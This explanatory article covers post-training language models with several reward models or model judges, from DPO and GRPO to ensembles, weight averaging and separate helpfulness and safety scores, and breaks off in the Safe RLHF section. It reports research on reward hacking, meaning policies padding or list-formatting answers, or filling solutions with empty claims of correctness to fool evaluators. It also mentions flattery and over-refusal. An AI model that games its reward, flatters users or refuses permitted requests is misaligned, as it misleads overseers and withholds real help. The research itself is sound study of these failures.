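# Aligning language models with several reward models or several model judges

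## What does it mean to align a model with several sources of feedback?

A large language model learns most of what it can do by predicting text. Developers then tune it towards answers that some source of feedback scores highly. The source may be people who compare responses, a program that checks arithmetic, or another model that imitates human preferences. This tuning is called post-training, which means all the training after the text-prediction stage that shapes how the model behaves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) uses "alignment" and "post-training" interchangeably. Textbook accounts usually assume one source of feedback. When a model is aligned with several, two or more scorers, which may themselves be models, provide the feedback, and somebody has to decide how to combine their judgments.

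### From predicting text to scoring answers

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that each next token (a word or a piece of one) becomes more probable given the tokens before it. This teaches the model to continue text, not to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to senators, gambling legislation and facts about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, answered in two sentences.

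Supervised fine-tuning is the first step of post-training. It uses the same training objective as pretraining but applies it to example conversations, and the model learns only from the response tokens. Preference training then uses whole responses, including bad ones, so the model also learns what to avoid. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this sequence in 2022. According to Lambert, its developers fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 examples, trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

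Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Sun and van der Schaar define the state as the text so far, the action as the next token, and the new state as the text with that token appended. Developers have to construct the reward from data, because nothing marks a summary as good the way the result of a chess game marks a win.

### Turning preferences into a reward

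The usual raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any response a score. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r(x, y) is the score of response y. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the data, where y⁺ is the response the labeller chose and y⁻ is the one the labeller rejected.

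This formula depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift hardly matters with one reward model, but it can matter when several are combined. Averaging their scores causes no problem, because the shifts cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The shifts can change the result if the lowest score is used instead, so the reward models must first be given a common zero point.

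Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that does best on this objective:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, and E is the average over training prompts x and over responses y that the policy generates. The reference model π₀ is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy differs from π₀. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the policy's own responses, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

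Their own method, direct preference optimization or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. The objective has an exact solution, π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it drops out when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

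loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Each DPO step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger update when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. Since DPO trains only on labelled pairs, several sources of feedback affect the policy mainly through which pairs it trains on and how they are labelled.

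Where developers do run reinforcement learning, they need to know whether a response did better than expected. The gap between its score and a baseline is the advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second large network to predict the baseline. The Chinese company DeepSeek removed that network when it introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for its DeepSeek-Math model, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) recounts. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

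Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / std(r)

Aᵢ is the advantage of response i, rᵢ is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the group has four responses. If one is correct, its advantage is about +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If two are correct, the advantages are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore magnifies rare successes and rare failures, and Lambert notes that some variants of GRPO leave it out for that reason.

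### Language models as judges

A reward can come from a model trained to output a number or from a judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare responses. A typical judge prompt contains the user's question, two responses, instructions to disregard their length and order, and a request for a short explanation followed by a verdict. Some developers add a rubric, a list of written criteria that the judge checks one by one.

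AI feedback means using such verdicts in place of human labels. Lambert credits Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) with starting the practice at scale. In its best-known part, a model uses a written principle to choose between two responses, and its choice becomes the label for that preference pair. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) also argues that, over time, people will find it increasingly hard to grade models whose abilities exceed their own.

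Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while cheaper AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Averaging over more judges reduces noise because random errors cancel out, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. Style is an obvious candidate for such a bias. According to *RightDiff* (2026), judges that work from a prompt alone, with no structured procedure, are prone to stylistic shortcuts.

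Developers also train models specifically to judge. These generative reward models write a critique before giving a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers moved from writing prompts to supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and then to reinforcement learning. It reports that generative reward models are more accurate than reward models that output only a number. But Lambert finds that they tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

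### A model that grades itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeatedly trained a language model on its own judgments of its answers, a form of what they call self-alignment. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A separate, fixed model then produced new prompts. For each prompt, the model being trained generated four responses and graded each one out of five, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the grades varied between attempts, the researchers averaged three for each response. They paired the best response with the worst, discarded ties, trained the model on the pairs with DPO, and repeated the process with the new model. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

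The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% before the loop to 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. The model also got better at grading. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that the loop mostly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

The models in that experiment are long out of date, but the loop is still a reference point, and later work has revealed a good deal about how it stalls. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) locates one cause in the DPO update. As the policy improves, its best and worst responses become more alike, so the push toward one and the push away from the other nearly cancel. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes another cause: a judge that stays fixed while the policy improves stops giving useful feedback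 and becomes easy to exploit. Meta-Rewarding, a successor method, adds a role in which a model grades the judgments themselves. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) derives guarantees for a version of the loop, but the reward in that analysis is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response. Training on this reward makes responses that were already likely even more likely, and it is doubtful how much the result applies to judges that write verdicts.

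### Why one scorer may be too little

Every scorer makes mistakes, and training favours responses that exploit them. Raising the score this way, without a matching gain in quality, is called reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of it. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. Its score served as the gold reward, the standard against which an experiment checks the reward model used in training. The team used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

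The proxy score kept rising. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold reward followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

R is the gain in gold reward, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d replacing the d inside the bracket. Larger proxies and more data helped. The KL penalty did not increase the gold reward at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

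They also calculated what would happen if a proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise. The gold reward would lag behind the proxy score but never fall. It did fall, so the errors were either systematic or less well-behaved than the calculation assumes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without an explicit reward model. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model, and lists ensembles of reward models among the ways to reduce it.

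Even an accurate scorer loses information, because it has only one number to give. A response can earn a middling score by being helpful and risky, or by being safe and useless. Lambert describes failures in both directions. Early chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o produced warm encouragement for a user who claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet". Preference data that rewards supportiveness more than accuracy can reinforce this kind of flattery, and nothing in a single total shows that one quality has paid for another. (Lambert is careful to add that the refusals also reflected system prompts and developers' choices about data.)

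Using a model to judge its own responses adds another bias, because language models prefer their own responses to those of other models, according to studies that Lambert cites. This preference distorts rankings in a benchmark, and in a self-rewarding loop it also enters the training data each round.

### Four ways to use several

In the simplest arrangement, developers train an ensemble, which is a set of reward models that all do the same job. They might train each model on the same preference pairs but from a different random starting point. They then combine the models' scores into the single reward r(x, y) that reinforcement learning maximises. A response that exploits a flaw in one model should get low scores from the others, provided that the models have different flaws.

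With one scorer per quality, helpfulness, safety, correctness and format each get their own score instead of sharing a single number. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a common, small example in which one rule checks whether an answer is correct, another checks its format, and the reward is the sum of the two scores. Developers can combine the scores before GRPO computes an advantage, or compute an advantage for each score and then combine the advantages. Either way, someone has to decide how much each quality counts relative to the others, or when one overrides another.

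When scorers cover different domains, their scores need not be combined, because a scorer for mathematics isn't useful on a poem. Developers can instead route each prompt to a particular reward model or teacher before any scoring happens. They can also train a specialist for each domain on its own reward and combine the specialists after reinforcement learning, either by averaging their weights or by using them as teachers for one student. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own responses and a teacher grades every token. Lambert counts the version with several teachers among the popular current recipes, though laboratories are far from agreeing on it.

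In the remaining arrangement, language models judge one another. Several models answer a prompt, the others compare or score the answers, and the verdicts become preference pairs for DPO or rewards for reinforcement learning. The feedback enters at the start of the process, in place of human labels. A panel of judges may train one outside model, or each member may learn from the others' verdicts. Peer judgment removes the most direct form of self-preference, since no model is the only judge of its own answers. But models trained on much of the same text may also favor the same kinds of answers, in which case ten verdicts can carry only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

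## Can several reward models stop a model from gaming its score?

Using several reward models can slow gaming, because a policy trained against an ensemble has fewer flaws to exploit. But the policy can still exploit flaws that every member shares. Researchers had measured both effects by the end of 2023. Later work has mostly explained them or looked for ways to get the benefit with less compute than a full ensemble needs.

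### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose developers have trained k reward models for the same job, and the models give a response the scores r₁, r₂, …, rₖ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining them:

mean: R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k

minimum: R = the lowest of r₁, r₂, …, rₖ

penalised mean: R = mean − λ · variance

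The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement costs.

The mean offers the least protection because one member's badly inflated score can pull the average up, and the policy can learn to exploit that member. With the minimum, a response earns a high reward only if every member scores it highly, so a single accurate member can block a hack. However, the lowest score always sets the reward, even when that score is wrong. The penalised mean uses all the scores but lowers a response's reward when the members disagree.

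The three rules can pick three different winners. In this invented example, three reward models score three responses to one prompt, and λ is 0.5:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 12 | **8** | 3 | 14 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 11 | 7 | **5** | 8 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | **5** |

Response A has the highest mean despite one very low score. B has the highest minimum score. C has the highest penalised mean because its scores are close together. Variance counts a surprisingly high score the same as a surprisingly low one, so B's penalised score would have risen from 3 to 5 if model 3 had given it 5 instead of 11. Penalising high outliers can help against hacks that work on one model, but it also penalises good responses that the other models underrate.

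### Five reward models against one

Coste and colleagues reran the overoptimisation experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Because human labellers disagree about a quarter of the time or more, the researchers also made a noisy version of the data by flipping 25% of the labels at random. The five reward models in each ensemble had the same data and settings but different random seeds, which changed the order of the training examples and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score.

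They first tested best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models reached a gold reward about 30% higher than the average single reward model when labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The gold reward never started to fall under the minimum or the penalised mean, and it fell under the plain mean only when labels were noisy.

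Reinforcement learning with PPO was a harder test. The minimum and the penalised mean reduced the fall in gold reward, but prevented it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the fall, and this stronger penalty also lowered performance considerably.

The team tracked how much the members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. This fits the suspicion that averaging lets the policy drift towards responses that some members overrate.

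An ensemble of four or five reward models gave most of the benefit, which added to the gains from larger reward models and more data. Fine-tuning extra copies of an existing model also takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger one, although five models must then score every response instead of one.

The synthetic labels probably make the method look somewhat better than it would with human labels. Random flips don't consistently favour any kind of answer, so they don't teach all five reward models that, say, longer answers are better. Human labellers do have consistent biases, and every reward model trained on their labels can learn the same ones.

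### Varying the pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels and asked where the differences between members of an ensemble should come from. Most ensembles start from one pretrained model and vary only the fine-tuning seed. The Google team also varied the pretraining seed, which changes a model's initial weights and the sample of text it learns from. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay faithful to the article.

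The 25 reward models performed similarly on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when the researchers used them to choose the best of 16 responses. Two models from different pretraining runs made different choices more than half the time. When one model chose a response, others from the same pretraining run also tended to score it highly, while models from other runs scored it much lower. Larger models showed the same gap.

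An ensemble with varied pretraining should therefore catch more errors, and it did. For best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, with 3-billion-parameter reward models and mean scores, the win rates over the initial policy were:

- 85.3% for the average single reward model
- 87.3% for five that differed only in fine-tuning
- 90% for five that differed in pretraining

The extra 2.7 points cost five pretraining runs. Few developers would pretrain a large model five times just to score responses.

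The choice of rule mattered less than in the earlier experiment, and the ranking changed. The mean was usually at or near the top, and Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum inferior overall. (They had dealt with the zero-point problem by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.) Cautious rules did slightly better only on Reddit summaries with the smaller reward models, where the team suspected that high variance was a bigger problem. The two sets of results may be compatible, because cautious rules seem to help when individual scores are noisy. Most of Coste and colleagues' reward models were smaller still, and many had learned from data with a quarter of the labels wrong.

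In the reinforcement learning experiments, a larger T5 reward model served as the gold standard. The scores it gave fell during training most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. But it was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so the team also used PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on that data, to compare responses. These comparisons revealed more reward hacking. A gold standard trained on the same data as the ensemble can share its mistakes, which makes the ensemble look better than it is.

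### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues next looked for ways in which the trained policies had changed that no ensemble had prevented. They found five.

After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's responses had a list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained less that could be wrong.

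In each case the members of the ensemble rewarded the same change, even though these ensembles had varied pretraining and were the most diverse available. The lists are especially hard to explain, because the 8% figure is no evidence that labellers liked them. The reward models seem to have extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues point to a known weakness of ensembles. Disagreement between the members is a good guide to uncertainty on close calls, but it understates uncertainty on examples far from the training data, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards such examples.

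### What averaging can guarantee

A theorem from Apple researchers makes the limit precise. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider the policy that maximises a reward minus the usual KL penalty. Let G(r) be the average gold reward of the policy that is optimal for reward r. They first show that similar rewards lead to similarly good policies:

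| G(r) − G(s) | ≤ C · sd(r*) · ‖r − s‖

Here r and s are two rewards, r* is the gold reward, and sd(r*) is its standard deviation over the initial model's responses. ‖r − s‖ is the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards on those responses. The constant C depends on the KL coefficient β and the size of the scores.

Let s be the gold reward and r the mean of n reward models. If the models come from independent training runs and their errors average to zero, the typical error of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the bound on the gap in gold reward. Compared with a single model, four models halve the bound and a hundred reduce it to a tenth.

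This describes a rate but gives no practical estimate of how many members a real ensemble needs. The constant C can be as large as e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest score in absolute value. With M = 1, that is about 7 when β = 1 and about 5 billion when β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run ensemble experiments because they regarded the effect as well established.

The theorem's important condition is that the reward models' errors average out to zero. If they don't, a weaker form still holds, in which the ensemble's policy approaches the one that is optimal for the biased average reward instead of the true reward as more models are added.

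Reward models tuned from one base will usually violate that condition. It helps to split the error of member i into three parts:

errorᵢ = d + b + uᵢ

Let d be the error from the shared data, b the error inherited from the base model, and uᵢ the random error from fine-tuning run i. Even if the runs are perfectly independent, as the theorem requires, averaging removes only uᵢ, however many members the ensemble has. If every member has its own pretraining run, b also varies and averages out, which would explain why Eisenstein and colleagues gained more from varied pretraining. The lists and the missing numbers would be part of d, because they persisted even then.

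### Why agreement is weak evidence

The penalised mean treats agreement as a sign that a score is reliable. Suppose five reward models all give a response a 7. Its true quality may be 7, or it may be 4, with all five models overrating it by 3. In both cases the scores are the same and the disagreement is zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, without further assumptions, no calculation on the ensemble members' scores alone can identify an error that they all share and that varies from response to response. Finding such an error requires some outside measure of quality.

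They also calculate how much such errors can cost in best-of-n sampling with K responses, ranked by their average score. Under a standard assumption that extreme errors are rare, the expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the K responses, is at most

2 · √(2 · v · log K)

where v measures the spread of the ensemble's average error. Going from 16 responses to 256 raises this bound by about 41%. Adding members lowers v only to the extent that their errors are independent.

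An experiment with language models as judges shows the same failure and a partial remedy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics without giving it the answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would reply "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" When the model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept climbing, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

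The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators from different model families (the Qwen model itself, a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral). This is stricter than averaging the probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and one gives it 1%, the ordinary average is about 75%, but the average log-probability corresponds to about 31%. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found empty formulas that most of the evaluators scored highly. The evaluators' weaknesses were too similar, even though they came from different developers and pretraining runs.

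A little outside information helped more than three extra evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer into 10% of the evaluation prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. School mathematics suits this method because every problem has a known answer that can be supplied. For helpfulness or tact, the outside measure would probably have to be human judgment, and Afrin and Shihab warn that such a measure brings its own errors. Random error in this gold standard looks the same as an error that all the reward models share. They suggest using two standards that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a judge from outside the ensemble.

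### One reward model built from several

An ordinary ensemble multiplies the cost of scoring, because every member must read every response. WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, avoids this. Ramé and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Developers train several reward models under different conditions, then average the models' weights instead of their scores:

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

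Here θᵢ stands for all the weights of model i. The result is one network of the original size. Training takes as much compute as for an ensemble, but scoring takes no more than with a single model.

Averaging the weights of networks from separate pretraining runs does not generally give a working model, because the networks organise what they learn in different ways. In practice, the reward models being averaged have to start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues noted that the work on weight averaging had dealt only with ensembles whose members differ in fine-tuning, which are less diverse than ensembles whose members differ in pretraining.

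*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) builds the variety into a single training run. It starts with a fine-tuned model and copies its feed-forward layers into eight "experts". One expert processes every token, and a small router picks two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training on preference pairs, the method merges the eight experts into one by a weighted average. The always-active expert has a fixed weight of 0.75, and the other weights are set using a sample of 1,000 preference pairs from the same training data.

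They compared the costs on a model with 1.1 billion parameters:

| Method | Training time | Time to score a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | about 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | about 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Eight experts, not merged | about 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Eight experts, merged | about 2 hours | 382 ms |

To compare quality, Fu and Xue trained policies against each kind of reward model and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the responses. The best merged version, trained with six routed experts per token, won 36.4% of comparisons with the single reward model and lost 21.3%. It also beat the four-model ensemble, though narrowly when the ensemble used the mean, with 22.0% wins, 17.6% losses and 60.4% ties. The version with four routed experts lost to the mean ensemble. Both merged versions generally reached higher gold scores during training than a WARM model made from three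 reward models.

These margins are modest. The best merged version won 36.4% of comparisons with the policy from before reinforcement learning and lost 29.3%. Its gold score still peaked and then declined, whereas the score for the same eight experts without merging kept rising for most of the run, so merging may remove some of the protection. All the experts also start as copies of the same layers. The gold reward model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to check, and this setup hid some of the hacking in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues.

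### Spending caution where the scores are uncertain

Disagreement can also control how far the policy moves. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, keep the mean as the reward and make the KL penalty depend on the response. For each response, the policy maximises

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where σ² is the variance of the members' scores. Doubling the probability of a response costs about 0.7 points of reward if the variance is 1, and about 2.8 points if the variance is 4. The policy can move freely towards responses on which the members agree, and has to stay near its starting point elsewhere.

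Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models with 2 billion parameters each, on the same data with the same settings, but the ten gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. The researchers then trained 80 GPT-2 policies with the variable penalty and 80 with an ordinary one, and evaluated them with a larger reward model. The average rewards, 0.34 and 0.31, were statistically the same, but the spread was much smaller with the variable penalty. With it, 5% of policies ended up worse than the model they had started from, compared with 29% under the ordinary penalty.

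Banerjee and colleagues' method protects against a bad training run but doesn't improve the typical one. Both groups in their experiment used the mean of the same ten reward models, so the benefit came from how the method used the variance, not from having more reward models. The method requires ten scores for every response. Their analysis also assumes that each reward equals the true one plus random noise centred on zero, which leaves out the shared errors that were hard to remove in the other experiments. If all ten models rewarded a hack equally, the variance would be near zero and would barely restrain the policy from moving towards it.

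### Two reward models that filter each other's data

A second reward model can also help before policy training begins. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) starts from estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels in open preference datasets are wrong. Reward models fit wrong labels slowly and erratically, so if a model still disagrees with a pair's label after some training, it is reasonable to suspect the label. But a model that discards such pairs from its own training data tends to reinforce its mistakes.

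Zhang and colleagues train two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model ranks the preference pairs by how strongly its scores support the label, then passes the top share to the other model to train on. If the developers expect 40% of labels to be wrong, each model passes on 60% of the pairs. Each run through the data also goes from easy pairs to hard ones, to keep the two models at a similar level. A version in which each model filtered its own data did worse.

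The team used Llama models with 3 billion parameters and flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset of human preferences. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy rose from 64.4% with ordinary training to 74.4% with mutual filtering. The breakdown is less flattering:

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | Mutual filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.4% | 85.2% |
| Chat Hard | 44.1% | 34.9% |
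| Safety | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| Reasoning | 72.5% | 86.2% |

Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning. On Chat Hard, which contains pairs that are difficult to tell apart, the filtered model did considerably worse than a coin flip. A filter that keeps the pairs that are easy for both models may well throw out difficult pairs along with mislabelled ones. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the improvement was small, from 60.0% to 61.1%.

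Zhang and colleagues trained the policies on the original dataset, with no labels flipped, and had GPT-4 compare their responses with reference answers. For helpfulness, the share of wins rose from 32% to 44% and the share of losses fell from 25% to 14%. For harmlessness, wins rose from 40% to 55%. The method requires training two reward models instead of one and estimating how many labels are wrong, although keeping anywhere from 70% to 90% of the pairs gave competitive results. If the labels consistently favor some trait, such as longer answers, both models would learn that preference and the filter would not remove it.

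## How are separate scores for helpfulness, safety and other qualities combined?

The members of an ensemble all measure the same thing, so when their scores differ, at least one of them is wrong. Reward modules each measure a different quality, such as helpfulness or safety, so their scores can differ and still all be right. For example, a flat refusal is safe but unhelpful. Developers still need a rule for combining the scores into one reward, and that rule determines which responses the policy learns to write.

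In a hypothetical example, a user asks how thieves get into locked cars. Response A gives step-by-step instructions, B gives a general overview with advice on protecting a car, and C refuses without explanation. One module scores each response for helpfulness and another for safety, both from 0 to 1.

### Fixed weights

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, R = w·h + (1 − w)·s, where h is the helpfulness score, s is the safety score and w is the weight on helpfulness. The choice of w alone can make any of the three responses win:

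| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | R with w = 0.8 | R with w = 0.5 | R with w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: instructions | 0.95 | 0.10 | **0.78** | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| B: overview | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | **0.75** | 0.87 |
| C: refusal | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.53 | **0.91** |

Equal weights put the overview first, but they also give the dangerous instructions and the useless refusal the same reward. The weights mean little without the range of the scores. If helpfulness scores vary ten times as much as safety scores, equal weights make helpfulness count about ten times as much. (Normalising rewards inside GRPO shifts the effective weights again.)

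Sums with fixed weights are still in use. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a recipe for training models to use software tools, adds five rewards with weights of 0.5 for validity, 0.5 for coverage, 0.2 for names, 0.15 for efficiency and 0.1 for arguments. It uses the same weights for four models from the Qwen and Granite families and changes only the learning rate. A sum suits this task fairly well because a slightly wrong argument only makes a tool call worse, but safety is harder to trade against other qualities.

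### A threshold that overrides helpfulness

Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chat models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a single reward model may struggle to do both jobs, because it has to prefer full answers on most prompts and refusals on some. Meta combined the two scores with a switch:

R = s, if the prompt carries a "risky" tag or if s < 0.15

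R = h, otherwise

Meta had tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. On the other prompts, it used a safety-score threshold of 0.15 as a backstop. Of the responses that scored below the threshold, 89% were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe responses.

Suppose the question about cars has no tag. Response A, which gives dangerous instructions, falls below the threshold, so its reward is its safety score, 0.10. B gets its helpfulness score, 0.60, which is the highest reward. C, the refusal, also gets its helpfulness score, but that is only 0.05. It ranks below A because the switch treats safety and helpfulness scores as if they were on the same scale. If the prompt has a tag, the reward is the safety score, and C ranks first with 1.00.

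Meta's safety model was a little less blunt than its name suggests, since a tenth of its training data concerned helpfulness. Meta found that this share especially improved its accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe. The two models were also less specialised than the design implies:

| | Accuracy on Meta's safety pairs | Accuracy on Meta's helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 64.5% | 56.2% |
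| Helpfulness model | 62.8% | 63.2% |

The safety model led the helpfulness model by only 1.7 points on safety, perhaps because both had trained on safety data. The lead grew to 4.4 points (94.3% against 89.9%) on pairs where labellers had rated one response significantly better.

In a separate experiment, Meta varied the amount of safety data used in tuning. More safety data made the models safer without lowering the average helpfulness score, but false refusals became more common. They stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more frequent on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Meta compared its finished chat models with other companies' models but not with a version trained on a single reward model, so we can't tell from Llama 2's success how much using separate reward models contributed.

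### A limit on harm, with a price that adjusts

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from a team at Peking University, treats harm as something to keep below a limit. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when giving one overall preference. One reason to use separate modules is that people answer the separate questions more consistently.

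The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, R. The safety data trained a cost model, C, whose loss pushes harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. This gives the cost a meaningful zero, which a Bradley–Terry score lacks. The policy then solves

maximise E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

where d sets how far below zero the average cost must stay. To enforce the limit, training gives harm a price λ and rewards each response with R − λC. The price rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, writes the update as

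ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · J

where J is a running average of the cost and α is a step size.

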